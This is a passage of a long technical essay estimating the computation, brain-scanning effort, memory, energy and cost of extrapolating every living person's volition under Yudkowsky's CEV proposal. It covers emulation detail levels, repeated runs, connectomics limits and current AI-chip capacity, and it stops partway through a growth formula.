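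On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility with MacAskill that moral change is a random walk and that people today have been lucky in where it has taken them. If so, a thousand years of reflection could undo the gains. MacAskill answered that moral progress isn't a random walk in general, because many forces act on culture and on what people believe.

If people's views change like a random walk, a longer run would do little to improve the answer, because the extra computing would mostly produce differences that depend on chance. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, so after 1,000 years views would have drifted about four and a half times as far as after 51. If steady forces guide the change, as MacAskill thinks, views could settle, although some of those forces, such as fashion, may have little to do with good reasoning.

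Some questions may need more than 51 years of reflection. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was extremely intelligent and morally committed and spent much of his life trying to work out how people should live, yet still thought slavery was justified. It's hard to tell whether he lacked time or something else. A year of conversation with freed slaves might have changed his mind even if another fifty years among the same companions would not have. If new information and different company matter more than time, a fairly short run could achieve a lot.

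Yudkowsky has another reason to be wary of very long runs, which is that their results may be hard to explain to the person as they are now. He calls this difficulty distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the result once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, he would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wants great distance to weaken the case for doing something much faster than it weakens a warning against doing something. If our remote future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, he thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

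A million years of reflection would presumably produce many of these incomprehensible volitions. The AI could use them to find out what people would bitterly regret, but it should seldom act on their positive advice. This seems to favour modelling decades or centuries of reflection rather than a million years, unless the run is mainly meant to find distant warnings.

An AI could also leave T open and keep running the models until people's answers stop changing. It would save the state of every model, so extending a run from 51 years to 102 would require computing only the additional 51. If it checked for changes each time the elapsed time doubled, it would run for at most twice as long as necessary. But it would be hard to tell whether answers had stopped changing for good. Large parts of the world accepted slavery for thousands of years before opinion turned against it, so an observer who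 stopped after a few centuries of stable opinion would have stopped too early.

### The reference case

In 51 years, or 1.6 × 10^9 seconds, 8.3 billion people live through 1.3 × 10^19 person-seconds. At 10^18 FLOP per person-second, the reference case requires 1.3 × 10^37 FLOP.

The table gives totals for other levels of detail and lengths of reflection. All assume 8.3 billion people and a multiplier k of 1, which covers running each brain once and nothing else.

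| Level of detail | FLOP per subjective second | 1 year | 51 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^32 | 1.3 × 10^34 | 2.6 × 10^35 | 2.6 × 10^38 |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^35 | 1.3 × 10^37 | 2.6 × 10^38 | 2.6 × 10^41 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^39 | 1.3 × 10^41 | 2.6 × 10^42 | 2.6 × 10^45 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^42 | 1.3 × 10^44 | 2.6 × 10^45 | 2.6 × 10^48 |
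| Proteins | 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^43 | 1.3 × 10^45 | 2.6 × 10^46 | 2.6 × 10^49 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^44 | 1.3 × 10^46 | 2.6 × 10^47 | 2.6 × 10^50 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^47 | 1.3 × 10^49 | 2.6 × 10^50 | 2.6 × 10^53 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2.6 × 10^60 | 1.3 × 10^62 | 2.6 × 10^63 | 2.6 × 10^66 |

Excluding the row for single molecules, the totals range from about 10^32 to 10^53 FLOP. Uncertainty about the brain accounts for more of this range than uncertainty about T. A million years with spiking networks takes only about twice as much computing as 51 years with electrophysiological models.

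Bostrom's estimate for simulating the whole mental history of humankind is a useful comparison. The final version of his paper assumes 50-year lives and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for a brain. Its factors multiply to 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, about fifteen times the 10^33 to 10^36 that he printed. The 2001 draft counted only 3 million seconds in a year, a tenth of the true number, and printed 10^32 to 10^35, which was also about fifteen times too low for its factors. He seems to have corrected the length of the year for the final version and raised the old result by a factor of ten, without correcting the multiplication.

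The top of Bostrom's corrected range almost equals the reference case by coincidence, because two differences nearly cancel. His 100 billion lives contain about twelve times as many person-years as 51 years for everyone now alive, but his highest figure for a brain is a tenth of the reference value of 10^18 FLOP per second. MacAskill's 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years would live through 10^14 person-years, twenty times Bostrom's figure for all of human history. Modelling them at the reference value would take about 3 × 10^39 FLOP, far more than either of the other two cases.

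Bostrom's simulators also have an easier task. They only need a history that its inhabitants find believable, so the simulated people don't have to match anyone in particular. If someone in the simulation notices an irregularity, the simulators can edit that person's brain, or skip back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. An AI extrapolating Fred's volition can't edit his thoughts this way, because it is trying to find out what he would think.

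### Why people have to run together

Requiring people to grow up together, rather than each "alone in a padded cell" as Yudkowsky puts it, affects how the computation has to run more than how many FLOP it takes.

The AI has to move all 8.3 billion people forward together and keep the current state of every mind available throughout. It can't finish Fred's 51 years before starting Steve's, because what Fred thinks on Tuesday may depend on something Steve told him on Monday, and Steve may have been replying to Fred. A smaller machine could take turns, computing an hour of one person's life and then the same hour of another's, but only for people who had no contact during that hour. Two people in conversation react to each other within a fraction of a second, so their models have to exchange information at least that often. A sentence contains so little data that exchanging it takes very little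 computing compared with the 10^18 FLOP needed to model each second of listening to it.

Simulated time also has to pass at the same rate for everyone. If some of the modelled people acquire larger minds that need ten times the computing, the AI has to give them ten times the hardware or make everyone else wait.

Interaction between people also makes repeated runs computationally demanding. A chance remark in one conversation can change what the listener says to the next person, and within a few subjective years the difference may have reached most of the population. To learn how else Fred might have turned out, the AI therefore has to rerun the rest of humanity too. This interdependence also makes it harder to model only a sample of people.

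Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably intractable for real-world prediction, but says the same of an individual's volition. The extrapolation he proposes could leave out social forces that people would judge not worth following, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Leaving them out would save hardly any computing, and would require deciding in advance, or by a separate extrapolation, which influences on people's opinions are legitimate.

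### Repeated runs

Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean how unpredictable someone's extrapolated volition is. For example, a person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. A single run would show the person either wanting the banana or not, so the AI couldn't determine the 30% chance from it. The model's own noise and chaos also make results vary between runs.

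To measure spread, the AI has to run the model several times with small random differences. If a conclusion has a true probability of p, the typical error after M independent runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/M. For the 30% case, a hundred runs give an error of about 4.6 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,100 runs.

A single run would not be enough for humanity as a whole, even with 8.3 billion people in it. Random differences among people would average out if they varied independently, but the people in a run influence one another and live through the same events. A persuasive book or a bitter quarrel between two large groups could shift millions of opinions in the same direction in one run but not in another.

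The number of runs therefore depends on how much these histories differ. Suppose the share of people who agree on something varies between histories with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. It would take about 170 runs to estimate the average share to within two points at 99% confidence, the precision in Yudkowsky's example. With a standard deviation of five points, it would take about 40. A hundred runs is a plausible middle figure, and it raises the computation in the reference case to 1.3 × 10^39 FLOP.

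Looking for rare disasters takes more runs. If people come to regret some decision in one run out of a hundred, the AI needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. CEV is supposed to give special weight to warnings, so the AI would have some reason to do the extra runs.

The first few runs could also show that the attempt has failed, if their results differ on nearly everything, and hundreds more would then be unnecessary. If a young AI finds too much spread, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way. He wants the same response to too much muddle, his term for wishes that contradict themselves.

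Spread can shrink as well as grow during the extrapolation. Fred may be undecided between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but a nicer Fred might predictably move to Australia. If most people's uncertainties disappeared this way as they became who they wished to be, a handful of runs could be enough. But someone who is undecided about what kind of person to become may also be undecided about thousands of smaller matters that depend on it.

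### Improved minds and revised rules

Sandberg and Bostrom find that most of the computing in a brain model scales with the number of synapses or compartments. A mind that "thought faster" because it had twice as many neurons, each with the usual number of synapses, would therefore take about twice as much computing.

If minds keep growing, the total rises faster than in proportion to T. If the computing each person needs grows by 1% a year, the total over 51 years is about 30% larger than it would be with minds of constant size, and over 1,000 years it is about 2,100 times as large. For a very long reflection, the growth rate could matter more than anything else in the formula except R, and nobody has proposed a value for it. MacAskill regards higher intelligence and greater empathy as improvements on almost any moral view, so his long reflection would presumably include some such growth.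 Yudkowsky warns that an extrapolation taken far enough may end in something too powerful and alien for anyone today to comprehend.

The procedure may also have to run more than once because people would want to change its rules. If they choose a different method that still models everyone, the AI has to start again. Ten rounds of equal length would make k at least 10.

Even in a single round, the AI is supposed to ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it asks what his volition favours. If he could answer only after years of reflection, the AI would need to run one extrapolation to decide what goes into the next.

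Different starting rules might also lead to different final rules, and people would endorse whichever ones they reached. Yudkowsky suggests that a CEV might survey the possible starting and finishing points to see whether one stands out. Surveying a thousand starting points in full would multiply the total computation by a thousand. If the programmers reject the outcome, he also allows them at least three attempts in total, but he strongly discourages sixteen.

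### Bodies and surroundings

People who reflect for 51 years need a simulated environment to live in. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate simulation, which gives a brain enough of the right input to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the real thing. They think a convincing environment may be necessary only where the emulated people's long-term mental well-being is at stake. Their well-being is clearly at stake here, since decades in a bare and confining world would probably affect what they came to value.

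Their estimate for a body starts from a detailed simulation of 30 arm muscles, which took 240 seconds per frame on a processor that performed a few billion FLOP/s. They multiply this by twenty to cover about 600 muscles and get roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, but don't give a frame rate. Assuming 25 frames per second and a processor that performed 3 billion FLOP/s, the result is nearly 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A cruder body would need far less computation. In 2008, a model with 200 rigid bones and simplified muscles ran on an ordinary workstation.

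Simulating the surroundings is estimated to take several hundred trillion FLOP/s across all the senses. Photorealistic vision is the most demanding, at 5 × 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, but that figure assumes full detail across the whole picture, and the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its view. Computing every sound wave in a room two metres on each side takes up to 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, though other methods need less computing. Touch needs updates about a thousand times per second. Balance requires hardly any computing, and taste matters only when something is in the mouth.

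Assuming 10^14 FLOP/s for the body and 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the surroundings, each person needs an extra 6 × 10^14 FLOP per subjective second. This adds 0.06% to the computation in the reference case, or 60% if a brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s.

A shared world might reduce the computing a little, since the AI can compute a table's movement once for everyone sitting at it. Each person still needs their own view of the table, though. The AI can also skip whatever nobody is looking at. Bostrom suggests leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, storing distant stars in highly compressed form, and filling in small details only when somebody uses a microscope.

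### Computers inside the model

This shortcut works poorly for computers. If a modelled person runs a program for a week and then reads the result, the AI has to supply that result, and in general it can only get it by doing the calculation. Bostrom therefore expects a simulation to represent every computer in it continuously, down to the individual logic elements. He considers this a small addition to the total computation at present, but says that as people build more and faster computers, simulating the machines might take more computation than simulating the brains.

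The AI could run the program directly instead of modelling the chips, so a calculation of 10^20 FLOP inside the model would take about 10^20 FLOP outside it. The modelled people would double the computing needed for the reference case if each used an average of 10^18 FLOP/s throughout the run.

They could reach that level well within 51 years. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the processing power a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. Suppose each modelled person starts with 10^12 FLOP/s and keeps spending the same amount on computers, and the slower trend continues. Their computers would overtake their brains after 38 years. Over the whole run, modelling the computers would take about five times as much computing as modelling the brains, which makes k about 6. With a hundred repeated runs and three rounds of extrapolation, the total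 is about 2.4 × 10^40 FLOP.

If the faster trend continued for 51 years, modelling the computers would take about two million times as much computing as modelling the brains. No such trend is likely to last that long, and the modelled people might have little use for so much computing. Still, the computers could easily become the largest part of the total, even though they start out needing only a millionth as much as the brains.

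The AI could forbid powerful computers in the modelled world, but that might make the reflection worse. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill wants AI systems to contribute arguments and new moral experiences to moral philosophy, while people keep the final judgement. A world without such help would also be an odd model of people who "knew more" and "thought faster".

The outer AI could save a lot of computing by answering the modelled people's technical questions itself. It could prove a theorem or design a vaccine once and reuse the result for everyone, in every run. But it would then be advising the people whose wishes it was supposed to discover. The risk of influencing those wishes seems small when the question is about a vaccine and much larger when someone asks for the best arguments against eating meat.

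The modelled people might also want to compute their own extrapolated volition. Bostrom discusses a similar case in which a simulated civilisation runs its own simulations, whose inhabitants then run more. The computer running the original simulation has to do the computation for all of them. He suggests that simulating even one technologically mature civilisation might take too much computing power, in which case the simulators would probably end the run as its people approached that stage.

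If the outermost level alone takes an amount of computing C, and each level inside it takes a fraction f of the computing used by the level that contains it, the total for all levels is C/(1 − f). This is twice C when f is one half and a hundred times C when f is 0.99. If the extrapolation contained a complete copy of itself, f would equal 1 and the computation would never finish.

Yudkowsky worried about a related loop, in which CEV predicts what people will come to value, but its own output will be one of the main influences on that future. In 2004 he was still working out what order to evaluate these in to avoid an infinite recursion. Limiting the computing available inside the model would keep the total computation finite, but the modelled people would then have to plan their future without being able to run the kind of extrapolation being run on them.

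## Can every living brain be measured and stored?

Before an AI can simulate how a person would reflect, it needs a description of that person's brain as it is now. No existing method can produce one without killing the person. Running models of all 8.3 billion living people would also take more memory than the world's total data storage, probably hundreds or thousands of times more.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people can emulate a brain without understanding how the whole brain produces thought. The local rules by which each part of a brain changes are probably much the same in everyone, so scientists might have to work them out only once. But emulating each person requires a separate database of the parts and connections in that person's brain.

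### How scientists map a brain

A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neurons and synapses. To make one, neuroscientists pump chemicals through an animal's brain as they kill the animal, to fix the tissue in place. They then take the brain out, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people proofread the result.

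The sections have to be this thin because the finest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide. With an image every 20 nanometres, one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images. If the software loses track in a single image, it may split one neuron or merge two, and proofreaders must find these errors. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of human cortex that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, but experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells.

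That sample came from a living patient, but it was less than a millionth of a brain. Mapping a whole brain destroys it, so the method can't be used on people who are to stay alive. Killing everyone to find out what they want would defeat the purpose of finding out. An AI could scan people as they died of other causes, but it might have to wait more than a century for the youngest people alive today.

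Newer methods have the same limitation. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed fixed tissue in a gel that swells, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. This also lets them label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. Barcoding uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match separated pieces of the same cell. A person would have to receive the virus while alive and be scanned after death. One of the better viruses that can travel through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells.

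### What instruments can record in living people

Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, covers the whole brain but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. EEG, which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, is faster but even less precise about location. To record single neurons in a person, surgeons have to put electrodes into the brain. In a study of eight surgical patients, a thin silicon probe called Neuropixels recorded up to about 100 neurons from one insertion, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. A hundred neurons is roughly one in every 860 million in the brain. Neuralink's long-term implant has 1,024 electrodes.

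Zanichelli and colleagues think a fundamental trade-off between resolution and coverage puts a complete recording of a human brain "permanently out of reach". This may be too strong. Elsewhere they say only that the barriers cannot be overcome with current or near-future technology.

Recording every neuron wouldn't be enough to identify a brain's circuits, because different circuits can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters usually have to stimulate one neuron and see how others respond. The methods available for living people stimulate large populations of neurons at once.

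*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) combines data on neural activity and wiring from one mouse. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was awake and watching images, then matched the recordings to an electron-microscope reconstruction containing half a billion synapses. An emulation needs this sort of data, but the dataset covers only a small part of a mouse's brain, and the researchers could get the wiring only from dead tissue.

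Sandberg and Bostrom consider it unlikely that a scanner could capture the wiring of a living brain from outside. The scanner would have to work through about 150 millimetres of tissue without harming it or altering the person's mental state. It would also have to cope with movement. In cats, each pulse of blood shifts brain tissue by 110–266 micrometres, thousands of times the width of a thin axon. They think only MRI could meet these conditions even in principle, but the diffusion of water in tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres. A cube of that width contains 57 million cubes 20 nanometres wide. One experiment achieved a resolution finer than 4 micrometres, but it took 30 hours.

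Sandberg and Bostrom also discuss a more speculative method, in which about 10^12 tiny machines would sit in or on a person's neurons and send out their measurements. The fibres carrying the data would take up about 30 cubic centimetres, or about 41% of the normal volume of blood in the brain, and might obstruct blood flow. They say it isn't yet possible to judge whether this could work. A superintelligent AI might manage it, but it would have to put machines into everyone's brain before it knew whether those people would, on reflection, have wanted that.

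### The size and cost of the scans

At a resolution of 20 nanometres, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 1.5 × 10^20 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). At one byte per voxel, scans of 8.3 billion brains would fill about 1.2 × 10^30 bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 forecast that the world's data storage would reach 16 zettabytes (1.6 × 10^22 bytes) in 2025, enough for about a hundred people's scans. Compression can shrink the images by a factor of up to 128 without making neurons harder to trace, but everyone's scans would still need about 600,000 times the forecast storage.

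The AI wouldn't have to keep all the images at once. It could trace one brain, save the connections and delete the scan. But Zanichelli and colleagues advise keeping detailed images in early projects, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. Tracing probably wouldn't add much to the total computation, since even at a million FLOP per voxel it would take about 1.2 × 10^36 FLOP for everyone, roughly a tenth of the reference case.

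Imaging is a much bigger obstacle. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams and average 100 to 200 million voxels per second, including downtime and sample changes. At the higher rate, one microscope would need about 24,000 years to image one human brain. Scanning everyone in ten years would take about 2 × 10^13 microscopes, or more than 2,000 per person. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running one microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so imaging a single brain would cost at least $200 billion.

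Scanning can be much faster at lower resolution. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of X-ray facilities, aims to image 0.2 cubic millimetres per second, which would cover a human brain in about 70 days. But its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, too coarse to show individual synapses.

Proofreading has been the largest cost so far. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that develops barcoding, calls human proofreading the one major cost bottleneck. It cites a projection that a single mouse connectome would cost more than the Human Genome Project. At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading one human brain would take about 3 × 10^11 hours, which is a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

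This labour is falling quickly. PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google researchers and others described in 2025, increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If the same gain applied to human tissue, one brain would still need about 1.8 million years of full-time work. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on earlier corrections to a fruit fly connectome. The model could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading workflow at 80% less cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a proofreader four years. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a method that cuts manual proofreading time by 33.4%. These gains can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different data and different parts of the job.

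An AI able to extrapolate anyone's volition could presumably do the proofreading, but imaging would remain slow because it is physical work, and the hardware has improved less quickly. Microscopes had 61 beams in 2015 and 91 by 2019. Harvard's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) describes an AI-enhanced scanning method from Harvard and MIT that makes electron microscopes work more like human eyes. Even with a thousandfold improvement, finishing in ten years would require more than two microscopes per person.

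### Memory for running the models

Once the AI has a model of a person, it has to hold the model's current state in memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory needed at each level of detail. For a spiking network, they allowed eight bytes for each of 10^15 connections, four to record where the connection leads and four for its state. This comes to 8,000 terabytes per person.

| Level of detail | Bytes per person | Bytes for 8.3 billion people |
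|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 5 × 10^13 | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| Spiking network | 8 × 10^15 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^16 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 | 8.3 × 10^27 |
| Proteins | 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^28 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 8.3 × 10^29 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10^21 | 8.3 × 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^36 |

Simulating a brain's electrophysiology takes 10,000 times as much computing as simulating it as a spiking network, but only a quarter more memory. Most of the extra computing goes into updating each part more often and with longer equations, which requires little extra storage. The memory figure for electrophysiology is probably somewhat low, since it allows one byte for each state variable and nothing for where the connections lead.

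The spiking-network figure may be too high. The reference value of 10^18 FLOP per subjective second fits a brain with 10^14 connections, which would need only 800 terabytes per person, or 6.6 × 10^24 bytes for everyone. But a model that learns must also store information about each synapse's recent activity, and backing up every person would double the total.

El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes (5,400 terabytes) of memory, so it couldn't hold one person at 8,000 terabytes each. Holding everyone would take the memory of about 12 billion El Capitans, which is roughly 4,000 times the world's forecast data storage for 2025. With 10^14 connections per brain, El Capitan could hold six people, but holding everyone would still take about 400 times the world's storage. Much of that storage is far too slow to serve as running memory.

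### The memory wall

Processor speed has grown much faster than the speed of the memory that supplies the data, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, has grown by a factor of 1.6. The speed of connections between chips has grown by a factor of 1.4 over the same period. Over twenty years, these rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by about 110 and connection speed by about 29. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times its memory.

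This affects brain models badly because they do little arithmetic on each piece of data. A spiking network that updates all 10^15 synapses 1,000 times per second has to read 8 × 10^18 bytes per subjective second, and does only about one FLOP for each byte. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it avoids most of this traffic but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the machine still has to store the inactive synapses.

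The AI could keep most people on slower storage and load a few at a time, at least while they are out of contact with one another. If it loaded each person, ran them for a subjective hour and saved them again, it would move about 6 × 10^31 bytes over 51 years, or one byte for every 220,000 FLOP in the reference case.

Conversations would require much more frequent swaps. If the AI swapped everyone every tenth of a second, it would move about 2 × 10^36 bytes, or one byte for every six FLOP, and would probably spend most of its time waiting for data. It could move less data by loading people who are talking to one another together, and by simulating each sleeper's whole night in one run. But it wouldn't always know who was about to call whom. When it guessed wrong, it would have to go back to a saved state and compute that stretch again. Even with a perfect schedule, it would have to store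 6.6 × 10^25 bytes.

### Inferring a mind from other evidence

Yudkowsky allows approximate models, so his proposal doesn't depend on detailed brain scans. An AI could infer a model of a person's mind from what they say and do, their genome, coarse scans of their brain, and whatever scientists had learned from the brains of people who had died.

Such evidence would not determine Fred's brain in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the idea of building an emulation from a recording of everything a person experiences and does. They estimate that a lifetime's recording would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths. That is at most two bits per synapse, and identifying which of 10^11 neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits alone. Much of the recording would also describe the world around the person, and hardly anyone has such a recording.

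This argument is stronger against emulation than against an approximate model. Human brains have much in common, which the AI could learn from other people, and many of Fred's synapses probably don't affect his conclusions. The AI needs only the facts about Fred that would affect how he reflects, but some of those facts may have left no trace in any record.

Suppose two possible Freds have said and done exactly the same things so far, but one privately doubts his religion. The records fit both equally well, so no amount of computing can show which one is real. Similarly, Zanichelli and colleagues say that a language model trained on a person's diary would probably invent something plausible if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions.

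The AI could ask Fred about his doubts, if he were willing to answer and understood them himself. Otherwise it could give each possible Fred a probability and extrapolate them all. The missing fact would matter only if they reached different conclusions, which would add to the spread. Extrapolating them all need not take more computing, because the AI could use a different possible Fred in each of the hundred repeated runs. More runs would give a better measure of the uncertainty, but the AI would need more evidence to reduce it.

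### Fitting a model to its brain

Even a complete connectome leaves many numbers unknown, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each neuron fires. Modellers usually fit these numbers by running the model, comparing its activity with recordings, adjusting the numbers and trying again. Zanichelli and colleagues call this step critical and potentially resource-intensive, but they don't estimate how much computing it takes, saying the amount varies too much with the model, the data and the method for a reliable general figure.

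By a rough calculation, fitting one person's model with a thousand trial runs of one subjective day each would add about 5% to the computing in the reference case. If each run lasted a subjective year, the fitting would take about 20 times as much computing as the reference case itself. Short runs might be enough to fit how neurons fire, but errors in modelling how a person learns could take months or years of subjective time to appear.

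Most of this may be avoidable. Researchers have found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in slices of mouse cortex. If scientists could learn enough such rules from small animals, they could calculate most of a model's numbers from a scan instead of fitting the model to each person separately. The Allen Institute expects that a human emulation would need some inference of this sort, because nobody can record all the neurons. For living people, though, the AI would have no scan to apply the rules to and no recordings to check the results against.

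## How far are today's computers from the total?

The supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would need about 240 billion years for the reference case, roughly seventeen times the age of the universe. All the world's AI chips together would need about 11 million years if they ran at their full rated speed, but they would run far below that speed on a brain model.

### The machines that exist

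Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so this arithmetic is very coarse. One H100 does about 1.98 × 10^15 such operations per second.

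*Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, or 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 8-bit format. Epoch AI's chip counts cover the five largest designers, and most of the individual estimates have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction. The stock has probably almost doubled since March, but the gap between it and the total is so wide that a twofold error makes little difference.

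The data centre with the most computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site first by electrical power.

The table gives the time each would need to model 8.3 billion people for 51 years, running each brain once and nothing else.

| FLOP per subjective second | El Capitan | Colossus 2 | All AI chips | People all AI chips could run in real time |
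|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 240 million years | 190,000 years | 11,000 years | 40 million |
| 10^18 | 240 billion years | 190 million years | 11 million years | 40,000 |
| 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^15 years | 1.9 trillion years | 110 billion years | 4 |

At the lowest value, the world's AI chips could model a population about the size of Canada's in real time. At the reference value, they could do this for a small town, but their built-in memory, at roughly 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, would hold models of only about 200 people. At 10^25 FLOP per subjective second, the value for a model that includes the brain's chemistry, all the chips together would run a model of one person at 1/250 of real time.

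### Why a brain model would run far below peak

The El Capitan figure counts 64-bit operations and the AI chip figures count 8-bit ones, so they aren't directly comparable. The 2025 estimates for brain models assume 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rough rule that doubling the number of bits halves a chip's speed. At 16 bits, the reference case would therefore take about 21 million years on the world's AI chips, and longer if slow learning requires more precise arithmetic.

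AI chips also reach their peak only when they multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. The equations for a neuron's voltage don't take the form of grid multiplications. An H100 runs at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside its grid-multiplying units, a thirtieth of its 8-bit peak.

Fetching data is a worse problem. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so a spiking network that does one operation per byte would use less than 0.2% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. An event-driven program reads less data, but the chip then has to read from scattered places in memory and wait for spikes from other chips. Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents are a better guide for work limited by arithmetic than by memory speed.

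The large simulations run so far support this. Feng and colleagues achieved 1% of peak speed. At that rate, the world's AI chips could simulate 400 people in real time, and the reference case would take more than a billion years.

The 2024 simulation by Lu and colleagues provides a check that doesn't depend on counting FLOP. It took about 910,000 processor-seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, with only about half of a human brain's synapses. At that rate, 20.2 million processors could simulate 22 people in real time. An H100 is presumably faster than the processors they used, but it would have to be about 1,800 times faster for the same number of chips to simulate the 40,000 people in the table.

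Better-suited hardware could recover some of this loss. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which are the main bottlenecks for brain models too. Chips' ability to simulate brains may therefore be growing faster than their FLOP/s, although nobody seems to have measured this directly.

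### Energy and money

Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of power for its computers, or 4.3 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP at its peak speed. The H100 chip alone, which Epoch AI lists at 700 watts, would use 3.5 × 10^-13. The estimates below leave out cooling, which Epoch AI says adds 20–50% to a data centre's consumption.

The reference case would take 5.7 × 10^24 joules. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to both Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and the International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. The world therefore used about 27,700 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, or 10^20 joules. At that rate, the reference case would take 58,000 years of the world's electricity, or 58 years with brain models that need only 10^15 FLOP per subjective second.

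Modelling one person in real time at the reference value would take 430 kilowatts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives the average American household's consumption as about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so each modelled person would use as much electricity as about 350 homes.

The price of computing depends on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion. If it ran at peak speed for five years without a break, it would perform 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP, so each dollar spent on hardware buys about 10^19 FLOP. At that price, the reference case would cost $1.4 × 10^18, more than 10,000 years of the world's economic output. Electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 12%.

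This is about $170 million for each of 8.3 billion people, or $3.3 million per subjective year. The cost per person would be $170,000 with the cheapest brain model and $1.7 trillion with an electrophysiological model. These prices assume that the computers run at peak speed. At 1% of peak, the reference case would cost $17 billion per person.

Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier language model takes around 10^26 FLOP. Modelling fifty-one years of one person's life at the reference value would take 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about sixteen times as much.

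### If growth continued

These figures will soon be out of date because installed computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. It estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will soon grow at about the same rate.

Suppose every AI chip in the world worked on the extrapolation from the end of March 2026, and every new chip joined in when it arrived. The number of years needed would be

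t = ln(1 + C × ln g / W) / ln g

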